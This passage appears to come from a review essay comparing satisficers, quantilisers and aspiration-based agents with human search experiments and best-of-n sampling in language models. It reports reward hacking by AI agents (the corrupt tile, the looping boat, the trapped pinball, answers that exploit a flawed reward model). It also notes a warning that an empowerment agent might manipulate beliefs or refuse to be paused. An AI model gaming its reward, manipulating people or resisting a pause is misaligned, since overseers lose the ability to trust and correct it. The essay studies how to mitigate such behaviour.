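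The paper's "quantilising agent" wanders until it has visited every state. It then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least α, goes there and stays. Despite its name, the agent is a threshold satisficer with a random choice added, not a quantiliser in Taylor's sense.

Suppose n states pass. At worst, b of them are corrupt and worth nothing, and the rest are worth α each, so the average true reward is at least

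α(1 − b/n).

Since n is at least (1 − α)N, the best guarantee comes from setting α = 1 − √(b/N), which gives

(1 − √(b/N))².

If one state in 1,000 is corrupt, the agent gets at least 0.94 out of a possible 1.

Randomness helps here only because the corruption is in states a maximiser would go to. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that choosing at random would gain nothing if states were corrupted at random. They compare random choice to shuffling a list before sorting it, which protects a fast sorting method from the particular orders that slow it down.

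The outcome also depends on what the agent randomises over. Suppose one action leads to an honest state worth almost 1, and 99 others lead to a corrupt state that appears to be worth 1. An agent that picks actions at random nearly always ends up in the corrupt state, while one that picks between the two states does so half the time. Randomising over whole policies has the same problem, because hundreds of them may collect their reward from the same corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues define a more general agent that chooses among policies supported by separate sets of states. They consider it impractical because it must first evaluate a huge number of policies.

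### The corrupt tile

The experiment used a grid of 25 tiles. One tile was corrupt, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. There were one, two or four goal tiles, each with a true reward of 0.9, and the remaining tiles were worth 0.1. Each agent had 100 runs of a million steps. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates the long-run reward of each action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. The softmax version chooses actions with higher estimates more often than those with lower ones, like the logit rule.

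The table gives the average true reward. The last column shows what a fair draw among the goal tiles and the corrupt tile would yield.

| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax | Random choice, α = 0.2 | Random choice, α = 0.5 | Random choice, α = 0.8 | Fair draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

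Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile, where it observed a reward of about 0.92. The random choosers observed about as much reward and usually obtained far more true reward, but their results varied widely between runs. With two goal tiles, an average true reward of 0.6 is what we would expect if two in three runs ended on a goal tile and the rest on the corrupt one. That would be a poor safety record if the corrupt tile stood for a disaster.

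With one goal tile, the three agents should do equally well, because their thresholds all lie between 0.1 and 0.9 and so admit the same tiles. Instead, the agent with α = 0.8 averaged 0.05, far below the 0.4 that the formula α(1 − b/n) guarantees with two acceptable tiles. The simulated agent probably departed from its definition in some way that favoured the corrupt tile. The stronger guarantee, (1 − √(b/N))², doesn't apply to this grid, because it assumes that good states are common, and at least 20 of the 25 tiles are nearly worthless.

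On the same grid, a real quantiliser with a uniform base distribution and q = 0.2 would pick at random from the top five tiles. With four goal tiles, these are the same five that the threshold admits. With one goal tile, they include three nearly worthless ones, so the quantiliser's average true reward is only 0.24, compared with 0.45 for a fair draw between the goal and the corrupt tile. But it lands on the corrupt tile one time in five instead of one time in two, so it does better if landing there carries a penalty of more than 0.7.

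Everitt and colleagues also speculated about a boat-racing game in which a trained agent circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly and losing every race. Circling scored only about 20 per cent more than winning, so an agent willing to accept a score 20 per cent lower could choose among many winning routes. Whether it would usually choose one depends on how many ways of circling score just as well, which is the same difficulty noted earlier with policies.

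### Three games with altered payoffs

Carey tested quantilisers on harder tasks and gave them records of human play to start from. Each task was a standard simulated environment with a changed payoff.

| Task | Payoff given to the agent | True reward | Human runs | What the maximiser did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | How far right the car is at each step | −1 for each step before the finish | 901 | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
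| Hopper (a one-legged robot) | Average forward lean | Duration of the run plus distance travelled | 3,835 | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | Game score | Score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | 380 | Trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it kept scoring |

Carey played all the Mountain Car runs by hand. The Hopper runs came from Carey and a student volunteer. The paper's separate counts for these, 1,462 and 2,273, add up to 100 fewer than its total. The pinball runs came from a public collection of Atari games.

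To build a quantiliser, Carey ranked the human runs by the flawed payoff, kept the top fraction q and trained a neural network to copy those runs. The imitator copied all the human runs. The maximiser learned by trial and error from the flawed payoff alone.

The quantilisers got more true reward than the maximiser in all three tasks. This result is encouraging, but the choice of tasks made it likely. Carey chose payoffs that a maximiser could exploit, and the pinball trick was already known. An agent trained on human runs would do well in this comparison as long as people seldom used the exploit.

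The comparison with the imitator is therefore more informative and much less favourable to the quantilisers. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, they did somewhat worse than the imitator. In Hopper, only the quantiliser with q = 0.01 did substantially better. Carey claims in the abstract that quantilisation outperforms the baselines on these tasks, but the results support this only for the comparison with the maximiser.

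Carey's paper is also inconsistent about which quantilisers were tested. The methods section gives q as ranging from 0.125 to 0.5, but the graph of results shows 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01. The one clear improvement over imitation came at a value of q outside the range in the methods section.

The pattern doesn't match the theory either. Taylor's guarantee held only in Video Pinball, where trapping the ball could only reduce the true reward. The quantilisers did best in Hopper, where they had no guarantee. This is probably because people whose robots leaned further forward also tended to do better at the real task. Ranking their runs by lean therefore picked out good runs, even though lean was a terrible thing to maximise. A worst-case guarantee doesn't predict how well a quantiliser will do when the payoff is a fairly good guide to ordinary human play.

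Small samples may have hurt the quantilisers too. At q = 0.01, the network had about 38 runs to copy in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball. Carey points out that the theory assumes access to the base distribution itself, but these agents imperfectly copied a sample from it. A poor result could therefore come from the learning method rather than the choice rule.

### Staying close in actions or in situations

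*Correlated Proxies* (2024) studies payoffs that track the true reward under ordinary behaviour but stop doing so when an agent optimises them. Hopper's lean is one example. The experiments covered a small gridworld and four more realistic settings, including traffic control, pandemic response and glucose monitoring. Each had a base policy, a starting way of behaving that plays the role of γ. In every setting, the flawed payoff correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but an agent trained to maximise that payoff earned much less true reward than the base policy did.

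The remedy in these tests was to penalise the agent for departing from the base policy. Penalising differences in the situations it reached worked better than penalising differences in its actions. This makes sense for long tasks, where small differences in action can add up. For example, a driver who steers slightly further left than usual every second soon leaves the road.

The result supports Kosoy's choice to limit how often a quantilal policy visits each state. But it doesn't test quantilisers, because these agents had a penalty instead of a cap. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) also uses penalised agents in several of the same environments. The flaws in the goals are simple. In glucose monitoring, for example, the payoff counts only the patient's expected costs.

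### Aiming for a target

A satisficer needs at least a certain payoff, whereas an aspiration-based agent tries to make its expected total equal a target or fall within a range. SatisfIA, a project led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, develops agents of this kind. For example, such an agent managing the climate would aim to keep warming between zero and two degrees without lowering global GDP, instead of maximising some function of temperature and GDP.

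Armstrong's doubly bounded satisficer had the same aim, and it could meet its bounds by choosing at random between extremes. *Aspiration based designs 2 formal framework basic algorithm* acknowledges this danger, giving the example of a system that must restore the pre-industrial temperature on average and could do so by randomly causing either an ice age or a runaway greenhouse effect. The proposed algorithm is designed to avoid such extremes by passing the target down from one step to the next.

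Suppose a household robot should bring home 2.5 apples on average. It can walk to the market, take a bus that arrives in time with probability 2/3, or stay at home. At the market it buys one or two packs of three apples. The robot works out the lowest and highest average number of apples each option allows, then sets a target for each option as close to 2.5 as possible within that range.

| Option | Lowest average | Highest average | Target for this option |
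|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Bus | 2 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Next, the robot picks one option whose target is at most 2.5 and one whose target is at least 2.5, then chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the average target 2.5. If the two options are staying at home and walking, it walks and buys three apples with probability 5/6, and otherwise stays at home.

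The robot can choose the bus with probability 1. The target of 2.5 is a quarter of the way from the lowest average to the highest, so if the bus arrives in time, the robot's new target is a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, which is 3.75. It then buys one pack with probability 3/4 and two packs with probability 1/4. Since the bus arrives in time two times in three, the overall average is ⅔ × 3.75 = 2.5.

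This hits the target on average if the robot's model of the world is correct and the original target is achievable. Any single trip may still go badly. With the bus, the robot comes home with nothing one time in three and with six apples one time in six.

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to several quantities at once. For example, a robot might have to buy ten oranges or apples in any combination, for at most one euro each. The acceptable totals form a region instead of an interval. At each step, the algorithm shifts the region towards what an action can achieve and shrinks it until it fits.

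Because many plans meet such a target, the designer can add safety criteria for choosing among them. One measures how unpredictable the agent could make the world from its new position if it malfunctioned or tried to cause disorder. Another measures how far the agent departs from a default policy, perhaps one learned from people. Dima and colleagues suggest only making safer actions more likely, because minimising any of these measures outright would bring back the problem of optimising a flawed function.

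### What the aspiration tests measured

None of the published tests seems to measure whether these agents do less harm when the goal is wrong. Dima and colleagues tested part of the computation. With d quantities, their algorithm needs d + 1 suitable reference policies. In random worlds with ten time steps, it found them after fewer than 2d + 1 attempts on average, for every d from 1 to 8. They also illustrated one run on a five-by-five grid. These tests suggest that the method is computationally feasible.

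*Aspiration-based Q-learning* describes an earlier version that learned by trial and error. That version did well at repeated choices among a few options with random payoffs, but poorly in more complex settings. The paper measured success by how close the agent's average payoff came to its target, even in a boat-racing gridworld, so the results don't show how much *true* reward the agent obtained.

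The learning agent often overshot its target. Early in training it underestimated future payoffs, so it chose the highest-paying actions to make up the expected shortfall. Only later did it learn to avoid further payoffs towards the end of a run. Unlike a maximiser, which only needs to know which action is best, an agent with a target needs to know how much the actions differ. Poor payoff estimates can therefore push an aspiration agent towards maximising, which it was designed to avoid.

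A simpler method subtracts each payoff from the target as the agent receives it. This was more stable in the experiments, but it can fail even when the agent knows all the payoffs. Suppose the target is 10, and the first action gives either 15, which ends the run, or 1, after which the agent can collect another 9. The agent reaches exactly 10 if it first gets 1, but if it gets 15, it can't remove the extra 5. If the two outcomes are equally likely, it averages 12.5 instead of 10.

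A target that is too high also causes trouble. In *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi, 2026), a simulated satisficer with an unattainable aspiration level never stopped exploring. Adjusting the level to the evidence reduced its losses, much as Simon would have expected. The payoffs were accurate, so the problem was the aspiration level.

SatisfIA rejects ordinary satisficing partly because of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An exact target has the same problem if the measure is wrong. Suppose an agent on Everitt and colleagues' grid aims for an average observed reward of 0.9. It could stay on a goal tile and get a true reward of 0.9. It could also spend eight ninths of its time on the corrupt tile and the rest on an ordinary one, for the same observed average but a true reward of about 0.01. Both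 meet the target, so any protection has to come from the additional safety criteria. A test against a flawed payoff would need to compare those criteria, and no such test seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026.

Heitzig's later paper *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) instead proposes an agent that favours actions that increase people's ability to achieve a wide variety of goals, without always taking the best one. A learning experiment in a gridworld gave encouraging results. The paper also warns that such an agent might manipulate people's beliefs or sometimes refuse to be paused, and calls for independent attempts to make the design fail. Heitzig's *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) repeats both warnings. This agent also tries to increase a function, so we can learn little from its results about agents that aim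 for a target.

### Small worlds and single agents

These simulations can show that a design fails. Nobody should trust an agent with a larger world if it goes straight to the corrupt tile on a grid of 25. Success is weaker evidence, because small worlds remove several of the hardest problems. Everitt and colleagues' agent visits every state before it chooses, which would be impossible in a large world and disastrous in one where a single visit does permanent harm. None of the agents could build a successor, so the simulations don't test Armstrong's worry that satisficers could create maximisers.

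The experimenters also chose the flaws themselves. They had to know the true reward to measure it, but a designer who knew it could correct the payoff function. The tests therefore show how a rule copes with certain kinds of error, and we have to judge whether unknown errors in real payoff functions are similar. Hopper suggests asking whether the payoff is a good guide within the base distribution. A designer could at least check this on a sample of human behaviour, if people can judge the results.

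Every test of random choosers and aspiration agents described here used a single agent. *Aspiration-based Q-learning* lists groups of agents, with and without maximisers among them, as future work. The risks could be quite different in a group. Suppose two agents act on separate copies of the grid with one goal tile, and a disaster happens only if both choose the corrupt tile. Two agents that pick any tile at random cause the disaster one time in 625. Two that choose with equal probability between the goal and the corrupt tile cause it one time in four, and two 0.2-quantilisers cause it one time in 25.

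## Experiments with people

We can't tell from a person's final choice whether they stopped at the first acceptable option, as Simon's satisficer does. If we don't know what they looked at, or in what order, any choice could have come from a satisficer who found everything acceptable and took the first thing they saw. Caplin and Dean (2011), in *Search, choice, and revealed preference*, therefore proposed recording how a person's provisional choice changes while they think, and worked out which records a satisficer could produce.

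### Stopping at a good enough sum

*Search and Satisficing* (Caplin, Dean and Martin, 2011) reports an experiment with students at New York University. Each student saw a list of 10, 20 or 40 amounts of money. Every amount was written in words as a calculation with either three or seven additions and subtractions, so finding its value took some effort. Students could select an option at any time and change it as often as they liked. The computer paid them according to the option they had selected at a random moment within two minutes, and they learned which moment only afterwards. They therefore had a reason to keep the best option they had found so far selected.

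The 76 students mostly moved from lower to higher amounts, as people do when they evaluate one option at a time and keep the best. Caplin and colleagues then estimated a stopping level for each task, assuming that all students shared it apart from random variation. The last column of the table shows how many options in a list would reach that level on average, calculated from the distribution of amounts, which had a mean of about $4.

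| Options | Operations per option | Missed the best option | Stopping level | Options that reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 11% | $9.54 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 3 | 26% | $11.18 | 1.2 |
| 40 | 3 | 38% | $15.54 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 7 | 47% | $6.36 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 7 | 59% | $9.95 | 1.7 |
| 40 | 7 | 81% | $10.84 | 2.7 |

Students kept searching below the level and stopped above it in about 86 per cent of cases with easy calculations and 78 per cent with hard ones. Tossing a coin each time would give 50 per cent. The rule fitted some students better than others, and a few very badly. A rule of searching for a fixed time fitted worse, because students who found a high amount early stopped early. Calculation errors do not explain the results either. A model in which students examined every option but miscalculated predicted that they would miss the best one 44 per cent of the time in the hardest task,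 but they actually missed it 81 per cent of the time.

The stopping level fell when the calculations were harder, much as Simon expected aspirations to fall when satisfactory options are hard to find. More surprisingly, it also rose with the length of the list. A satisficer with a fixed α would keep the same level, and so would someone who wanted an option from the top tenth, because the longer lists came from the same distribution of amounts. The last column better fits a person who wants one of the best k options, with k near 1 for easy calculations and near 2 for hard ones. Part of this pattern may come from the method, though, because the experimenters counted a search as continuing only if the student later switched, and a longer list offers more options to switch to.

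The results also bear on the old suspicion that a satisficer is just a maximiser who counts the cost of searching. Such a maximiser should stop at the level r where

average gain over r from one more look = cost of one more look.

The number of options left doesn't enter this equation, so the level shouldn't depend on the length of the list. In an ordinary version of the task, where only the final choice counted, the level for easy calculations was $10.05 with ten options and $16.38 with forty. For both levels to be optimal, the effort of one more look would have to have been worth about 32 cents in the short list and 6 cents in the long one, although the calculations were equally hard. In the version with a random payment moment, later effort was less likely to count, so students should also have become less demanding as time passed. But a falling level explained their choices no better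 than a fixed one. Caplin and colleagues suggest that the students followed a rule of thumb that works tolerably in many settings, as Simon had proposed.

About half the students searched the screen from top to bottom, and they did worse when the best option was near the bottom.

### Three seconds to choose a snack

The results of an eye-tracking experiment were less favourable to satisficing. In *Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure* (2011), Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues asked 41 hungry Caltech students to rate 70 snacks from −5 to 5. The students then chose from sets of 4, 9 or 16 snacks, with three seconds for each choice, while a camera recorded where they looked. Afterwards they could eat the snack they had picked in one randomly drawn round.

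The chance that a snack ended the search rose gradually with its rating and never passed 50 per cent, even in the first two seconds, when students still had time to look further. If students stop at a fixed threshold, that chance should jump from near 0 to near 1 once the rating is high enough. Pooling students with different thresholds would smooth out the jump, but it wouldn't easily explain why the highest-rated snacks ended the search less than half the time.

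The students weren't maximisers with free search either, who would keep looking until they ran out of snacks or time. They became steadily more likely to stop with each snack they saw. Reutskaja and colleagues found that the best-fitting model was a hybrid in which the chance of stopping rises with both the time spent and the best rating so far. After they stopped looking, the students chose the best snack they had seen 76 per cent of the time in sets of four and 69 per cent in sets of sixteen. Picking at random among the snacks they had seen would give 30 and 18 per cent.

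The results of the two experiments are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. Caplin and colleagues also allowed the stopping level to vary randomly between decisions, which makes the chance of stopping rise smoothly near the threshold. Looking at a snack also took about a third of a second, much less time than working out a sum with seven operations, so participants had little reason to stop at the first good snack.

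People may instead decide in advance how many options to look at and then take the best of them. Dean (2017) points out how records of search could reveal this. A satisficer chooses the last option it looked at, unless it has looked at them all, while someone with a fixed number of looks will often go back to an earlier one. The second person takes the best of n samples, which is close to what a quantiliser does.

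### Deciding from a few mental samples

People may also sample possibilities in their heads. *One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) discusses a study that asked people, for example, to estimate a cake's total baking time if it had already been in the oven for 45 minutes. The middle answer was close to the best estimate from real baking times, but individual answers varied about as much as real baking times do. We would expect this if each person thought of one or two cakes and based their answer on those. Similarly, when people learned to sort objects into two categories, the group's average matched an ideal calculation over all possible sorting rules, but each person seemed to use only one or a few.

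Deciding this way is less wasteful than it sounds. Suppose one of two options is right with probability p, where p is at least ½, and each mental sample points to that option with probability p. Someone who follows a single sample is right with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

At p = 0.7, this is 0.58, compared with 0.7 for always taking the likelier option. If p is equally likely to be anywhere between ½ and 1, guessing is right half the time. Choosing from one sample raises this to ⅔, from three samples to 0.7, and from unlimited samples to ¾. The first sample therefore gives two thirds of the possible improvement.

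Drawing more samples also takes time that could go to other decisions. Vul and colleagues calculate that one sample per decision gives the highest reward per unit of time if a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains and acting takes less than about ten times as long as drawing a sample.

Vul's decision-maker is probably the closest human counterpart to a quantiliser, but it samples possible states of the world instead of options. It then takes the option that does best in those states, much as agents in a sampling equilibrium learn from a few real trials. This process doesn't cap how often the person takes any option, and the samples may not be representative. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* starts from evidence that extreme events affect people's decisions more than moderate ones, and argues that this could be a sensible use of limited time.

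### Questionnaires

Psychologists have also tried to sort people into maximisers and satisficers with questionnaires. The best-known one, which Barry Schwartz and colleagues published in 2002, has thirteen statements on topics such as searching for better options and never settling for second best. People who agree more strongly count as maximisers. On average, they reported more regret and less happiness. In a later study of graduates looking for work, those with high scores found jobs with starting salaries about 20 per cent higher but were less satisfied with those jobs.

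These correlations don't show that maximising makes people unhappy, and critics doubt that the questionnaire measures a single trait, because it combines high standards, long searches and difficulty in deciding. Someone can have high standards without finding decisions difficult, and later work linked unhappiness more to the difficulty and the searching than to the standards. High standards also don't show that someone is a maximiser, since a satisficer can have a very high aspiration level. The same person might also maximise when choosing a career and satisfice when choosing a snack.

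### The 11–20 game

When an outcome depends on several people's choices, a person's best option depends on what they expect the others to do. *The 11–20 Money Request Game* (Arad and Rubinstein, 2012) studied this with economics students in Tel Aviv. Each of two players requests a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receives that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more shekels.

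The game has no pure Nash equilibrium, because someone can always do better by undercutting the other player or, if the other asks for 11, by asking for 20. In the mixed equilibrium, every request that players make earns 20 on average. For example, a request for 19 earns 19 plus 20 times the chance that the other player asks for 20, so this chance must be 5 per cent. The table compares this equilibrium with the choices of the 108 students who played the basic game. The last row shows what each request would earn on average against those students.

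| Request | 11–14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed Nash equilibrium | 0% | 25% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 5% |
| Students | 13% | 1% | 6% | 32% | 30% | 12% | 6% |
| Average payoff | 14.2 or less | 16.2 | 22.4 | 23.0 | 20.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |

The mixed equilibrium predicts roughly the right range of requests but puts half its probability on 15 and 16, which only 7 per cent of the students chose. The ε-equilibrium predicts their choices far less well. None exists for ε below 8, and from there until ε reaches 18, both players ask for 11 or 12 in every ε-equilibrium. Two students picked at random would form such a pair less than 0.2 per cent of the time.

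If players accept either of their two best replies, the equilibria are 20 with 20 and 20 with 19. A request for 20 is always at least second best, because nothing else pays more without the bonus. Pradelski and Tarbush describe the students' high requests as consistent with top-k play for k up to 4. We can check this by pairing the students at random:

| k | Equilibrium pairs out of 100 | Share of student pairs in equilibrium |
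|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2% |
| 3 | 8 | 14% |
| 4 | 15 | 54% |

At k = 2, the students do slightly worse than people choosing numbers blindly, who would land on an equilibrium 3 per cent of the time. The fit becomes good only at k = 4, the first value that allows the common pairing of 17 with 18.

The last row of the first table shows that 17, the most popular request, was also the best reply to the group as a whole, so even that fit isn't evidence that the students settled for their fourth-best option. Arad and Rubinstein explain the results by steps of reasoning: 20 is the obvious request, 19 beats it, 18 beats 19, and 17 beats 18. When they asked the students afterwards to explain their choices, almost all who had picked 17, 18 or 19 described reasoning of this kind, although it was less common among those who chose 17. These students seem to have been maximising against a guess about the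 other player. They played only once and couldn't see the other's request, so they had no chance to correct a wrong guess.

Giving up another guaranteed shekel with each further step doesn't seem to be why students stopped at 17. Arad and Rubinstein tested this with a version in which every number from 11 to 19 guarantees the same 17 shekels, and about 85 per cent of players still chose 17 or more.

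Random error probably matters as well. *Noisy Introspection in the 11–20 Game* (Goeree, Louis and Zhang, 2018) replicated the basic result and used several models to predict play in five similar games. The best predictions came from models in which players make errors and expect others to make them too. But Wolff (2023) found that about a quarter of players in the main game studied expect others to choose near the middle of the range. Quantal response doesn't readily explain how these players act on that belief, and the same pattern appears in the 11–20 game.

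### Games that separate the predictions

Pradelski and Tarbush invented the Double or Dozen game to distinguish theories that make similar predictions in the 11–20 game. Two brothers each write down a number from 1 to 10. If the numbers differ, each gets his own number, and the brother with the smaller number gets 12 more. If they match, each gets double his number.

Undercutting by one is again the best reply, except to 1. But if both write 10, each gets 20, and switching to 9 would earn only 21. Both writing 10 is the only equilibrium with k = 2 and the only one with ε = 1. In one mixed Nash equilibrium, by contrast, each brother writes 1 with probability 0.2 and every other number with a probability between 0.08 and 0.1, for an average payoff of only 10.8. Quantal response and sampling equilibrium also predict low or widely spread numbers.

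Running both games would therefore be a good test. Top-k play with a small k predicts high numbers in both, while ε-equilibrium predicts low numbers in the first and high in the second. Pradelski and Tarbush report no experiment with Double or Dozen, so for now the game shows only how the theories differ.

They designed another game to distinguish top-k play from step-by-step reasoning. In the Halving game, players request 1 to 10 marbles and normally get what they ask for. A player who asks for half the other's request, rounded down, gets 11 and leaves the other with nothing. There is another exception for requests for 1. With k = 2, both players ask for 10, while people who reason two or more steps ahead ask for 5 or fewer.

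Kaushik Basu introduced the Traveler's Dilemma in 1994. In a small version, two players each request between $2 and $11. If the requests match, both get that amount. Otherwise both get the lower amount, plus $2 for the player who requested it and minus $2 for the other. Undercutting the other player by $1 earns $1 more than matching their request, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to request $2. In experiments, people tend to request large amounts.

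Settling for slightly less than the best can explain this. Matching the other player's request is always the best or second-best reply and earns at most a dollar less than the best, so every matching pair is an equilibrium with k = 2 or ε = 1. These pairs include both the high requests people make and the low ones they tend to avoid, so the theory needs a further reason why people choose high requests. Fairness is another possible explanation. Arad and Rubinstein point out that undercutting in this game takes money from the other player, which some people may dislike, whereas in the 11–20 game it costs the other player nothing.

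### What choices can reveal

Even perfect data on choices may not show which rule people follow. *Order-k Rationality* (Barberà, De Clippel and colleagues, 2022) studies people who pick one of their top k options, where k can depend on the list. Such a person might examine only part of the list and take the best option there, set a threshold after sampling a few options, or accept anything in the top fifth, as a set-valued quantiliser with q = 0.2 does. If we only see that people sometimes choose their second-best option from ten, they could be following any of these rules.

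Adding poor options to the list can help distinguish a quantiliser from a threshold satisficer, because it makes the quantiliser less selective but doesn't affect the satisficer. Records of how people search can also help, as the experiments with sums and snacks showed.

Choice data can still rule out a particular k. Pradelski and Tarbush adapt a test by Barberà and colleagues to games. It takes one player at a time and groups together the rounds in which everyone else made the same choices. Within each group, it tries to build a ranking of the player's options from the bottom up:

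1. Place every option that the player never chose at the bottom.
2. Find each remaining option that has enough placed options below it. In every list of m options from which the player chose it, at least m − k others must already have a place. Put these options next.
3. Repeat until every option has a place or no more will fit.

Some ranking makes every choice one of the top k if and only if the procedure places all the options.

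For example, suppose k = 2 and a player chooses A from {A, B, C}, B from {B, C, D}, C from {C, D, A} and D from {D, A, B}. The test fails because no option can go at the bottom. The player chose each option from a list of three, so whichever one they like least must have ranked third in its list, which is too low for k = 2. If the player had chosen A from the last list, the choices would fit k = 2, with D at the bottom, B and C above it, and A at the top.

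The test is fast because its running time grows only polynomially with the numbers of players, options and observations. Raising k never turns a pass into a failure, so a researcher can find the smallest k that fits by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. Pradelski and Tarbush suggest using this method to see whether k rises as games become more complex or falls as players become more sophisticated. Complexity may raise k, since the students who searched for sums of money stopped at roughly the best option when the calculations were easy and at one of the best two or three when they were hard.

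## Language models that choose among samples

Language-model systems commonly use best-of-n sampling, in which the system draws n answers to the same prompt, scores them, and returns the one with the highest score. The scores usually come from a reward model, a second network that developers train to predict which of two answers people will prefer. The language model supplies the base distribution γ, and the reward model supplies the payoff function u.

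### The quantiliser's cap

Best-of-n can return an answer x only if x comes up in at least one of the n draws. The chance of that is at most nγ(x), so

(probability that best-of-n returns x) ≤ nγ(x).

A quantiliser with q = 1/n has the same cap. Taylor's limit on hidden loss depends only on this cap, so it also applies to best-of-n, whose expected hidden loss is at most n times that of the base model.

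But best-of-n isn't quite a quantiliser. The percentile of an answer is the share of the base distribution that scores lower. All n draws fall below percentile u with probability uⁿ, so the returned answer's percentile has density nuⁿ⁻¹. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same density. A 0.1-quantiliser instead samples from the top tenth of the base distribution, with every percentile in that tenth equally likely. The table compares the two, giving KL divergence from the base model in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

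| | Best-of-10 | 0.1-quantiliser |
|---|---|---|
| Largest factor by which an answer becomes more likely | 10 | 10 |
| Average percentile | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Chance of an answer from the top tenth | 0.65 | 1 |
| Chance of an answer from the top hundredth | 0.096 | 0.10 |
| KL divergence from the base model | 1.40 | 2.30 |

In general, best-of-n sampling has an average percentile of n/(n + 1) and a divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. For a q-quantiliser, the average percentile is 1 − q/2 and the divergence is log(1/q).

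The quantiliser had to score higher on percentile, because no strategy within the cap has a higher expected payoff. Best-of-10 has a lower expected payoff and offers only slightly better protection from the most extreme answers. If all the hidden loss lies in the top hundredth, best-of-10 multiplies it by 9.6 and the quantiliser by 10.

Best-of-10 stays closer to the base model on average than a quantiliser with q = 2/11, which has the same average percentile. The quantiliser has a higher divergence, 1.70, but a lower cap, 5.5. Which of the two is more cautious therefore depends on whether we measure the average divergence or the largest ratio.

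A system can get closer to a true quantiliser by drawing N answers and picking one of the best k at random, which gives a cap of N/k. Picking from the best two of 20 keeps the cap at 10 and raises the average percentile to 0.93. Picking from the best ten of 100 raises it to 0.946 but takes ten times as many samples as best-of-10.

The cap applies only to one whole answer. If an agent uses best-of-10 at each of twenty steps, the factors multiply, as they do in repeated quantilising, and can make some courses of action 10²⁰ times as likely.

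### When more samples make the answer worse

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of comparisons needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then selected answers by proxy score and checked those answers' gold scores.

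The gold score first rose and then fell as n grew. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score fitted

d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues found this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. It implies that the gain returns to zero at four times the divergence where it peaks. If the peak were at 2.5 nats, or about n = 32, best-of-60,000 would be no better than a single answer from the base model.

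More data and larger proxies gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. The gold score peaked at nearly the same divergence whether the language model had 1.2 billion or 6 billion parameters.

The fall probably comes from the link between the proxy's errors and quality that Kwa and colleagues suspect. Ordinary noise can't explain it, because if the errors followed a bell curve and were independent of quality, more selection would keep raising the gold score. Suppose instead that a reward model makes large errors only on middling answers. Its highest scores then go almost entirely to middling answers that it greatly overrates, so more selection can't raise quality beyond the middling range, even if the model is right on average at every level of quality.

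### One turning point

Khalaf and colleagues proved that, under fairly general conditions, the average true reward changes direction at most once as n grows. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", which is too strong, since a steady rise is one of the four possibilities.

An example shows how the turn comes about and how a quantiliser compares. Suppose the true value of each answer equals its percentile, except that the top 1 per cent of answers exploit a flaw in the reward model and are worth nothing. The average true value of best-of-n is then

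0.99ⁿ⁺¹ × n/(n + 1).

| n | Best-of-n | Quantiliser with q = 1/n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| 30 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 0 |

At n = 10 the quantiliser does better because it picks only from the top tenth of answers. At n = 100 it always picks a flawed answer, because the top hundredth contains nothing else, whereas best-of-100 draws no flawed answers 37 per cent of the time. Best-of-n therefore does less badly when the designer sets n too high.

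Because the true score changes direction at most once as n increases, a simple numerical search can find the best n. Khalaf and colleagues' method, HedgeTune, does this, but it needs true scores for a sample of answers. Developers can get these scores if they have a slower, more reliable judge. They can't use HedgeTune to avoid the hidden loss if nobody can recognise it.

Khalaf and colleagues also tested a softer rule that draws n answers and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λ × score), like the logit rule from economics. Because it still chooses among n draws, the cap of n still applies. In one experiment they took 60,000 answers from Pythia-1.4B, a small open language model, and made the proxy misleading only for the top 5 per cent. From about n = 50, the softer rule with a well-chosen λ gave a true reward about 10 per cent higher than best-of-n. They then trained proxies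 with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, in some cases with 25 per cent label noise. Where the true reward rose and then fell, stopping at the right n or choosing the right λ avoided the fall. Where the proxy always conflicted with the true reward, it was best to use the base model unchanged.

### Errors grow with the square root of n

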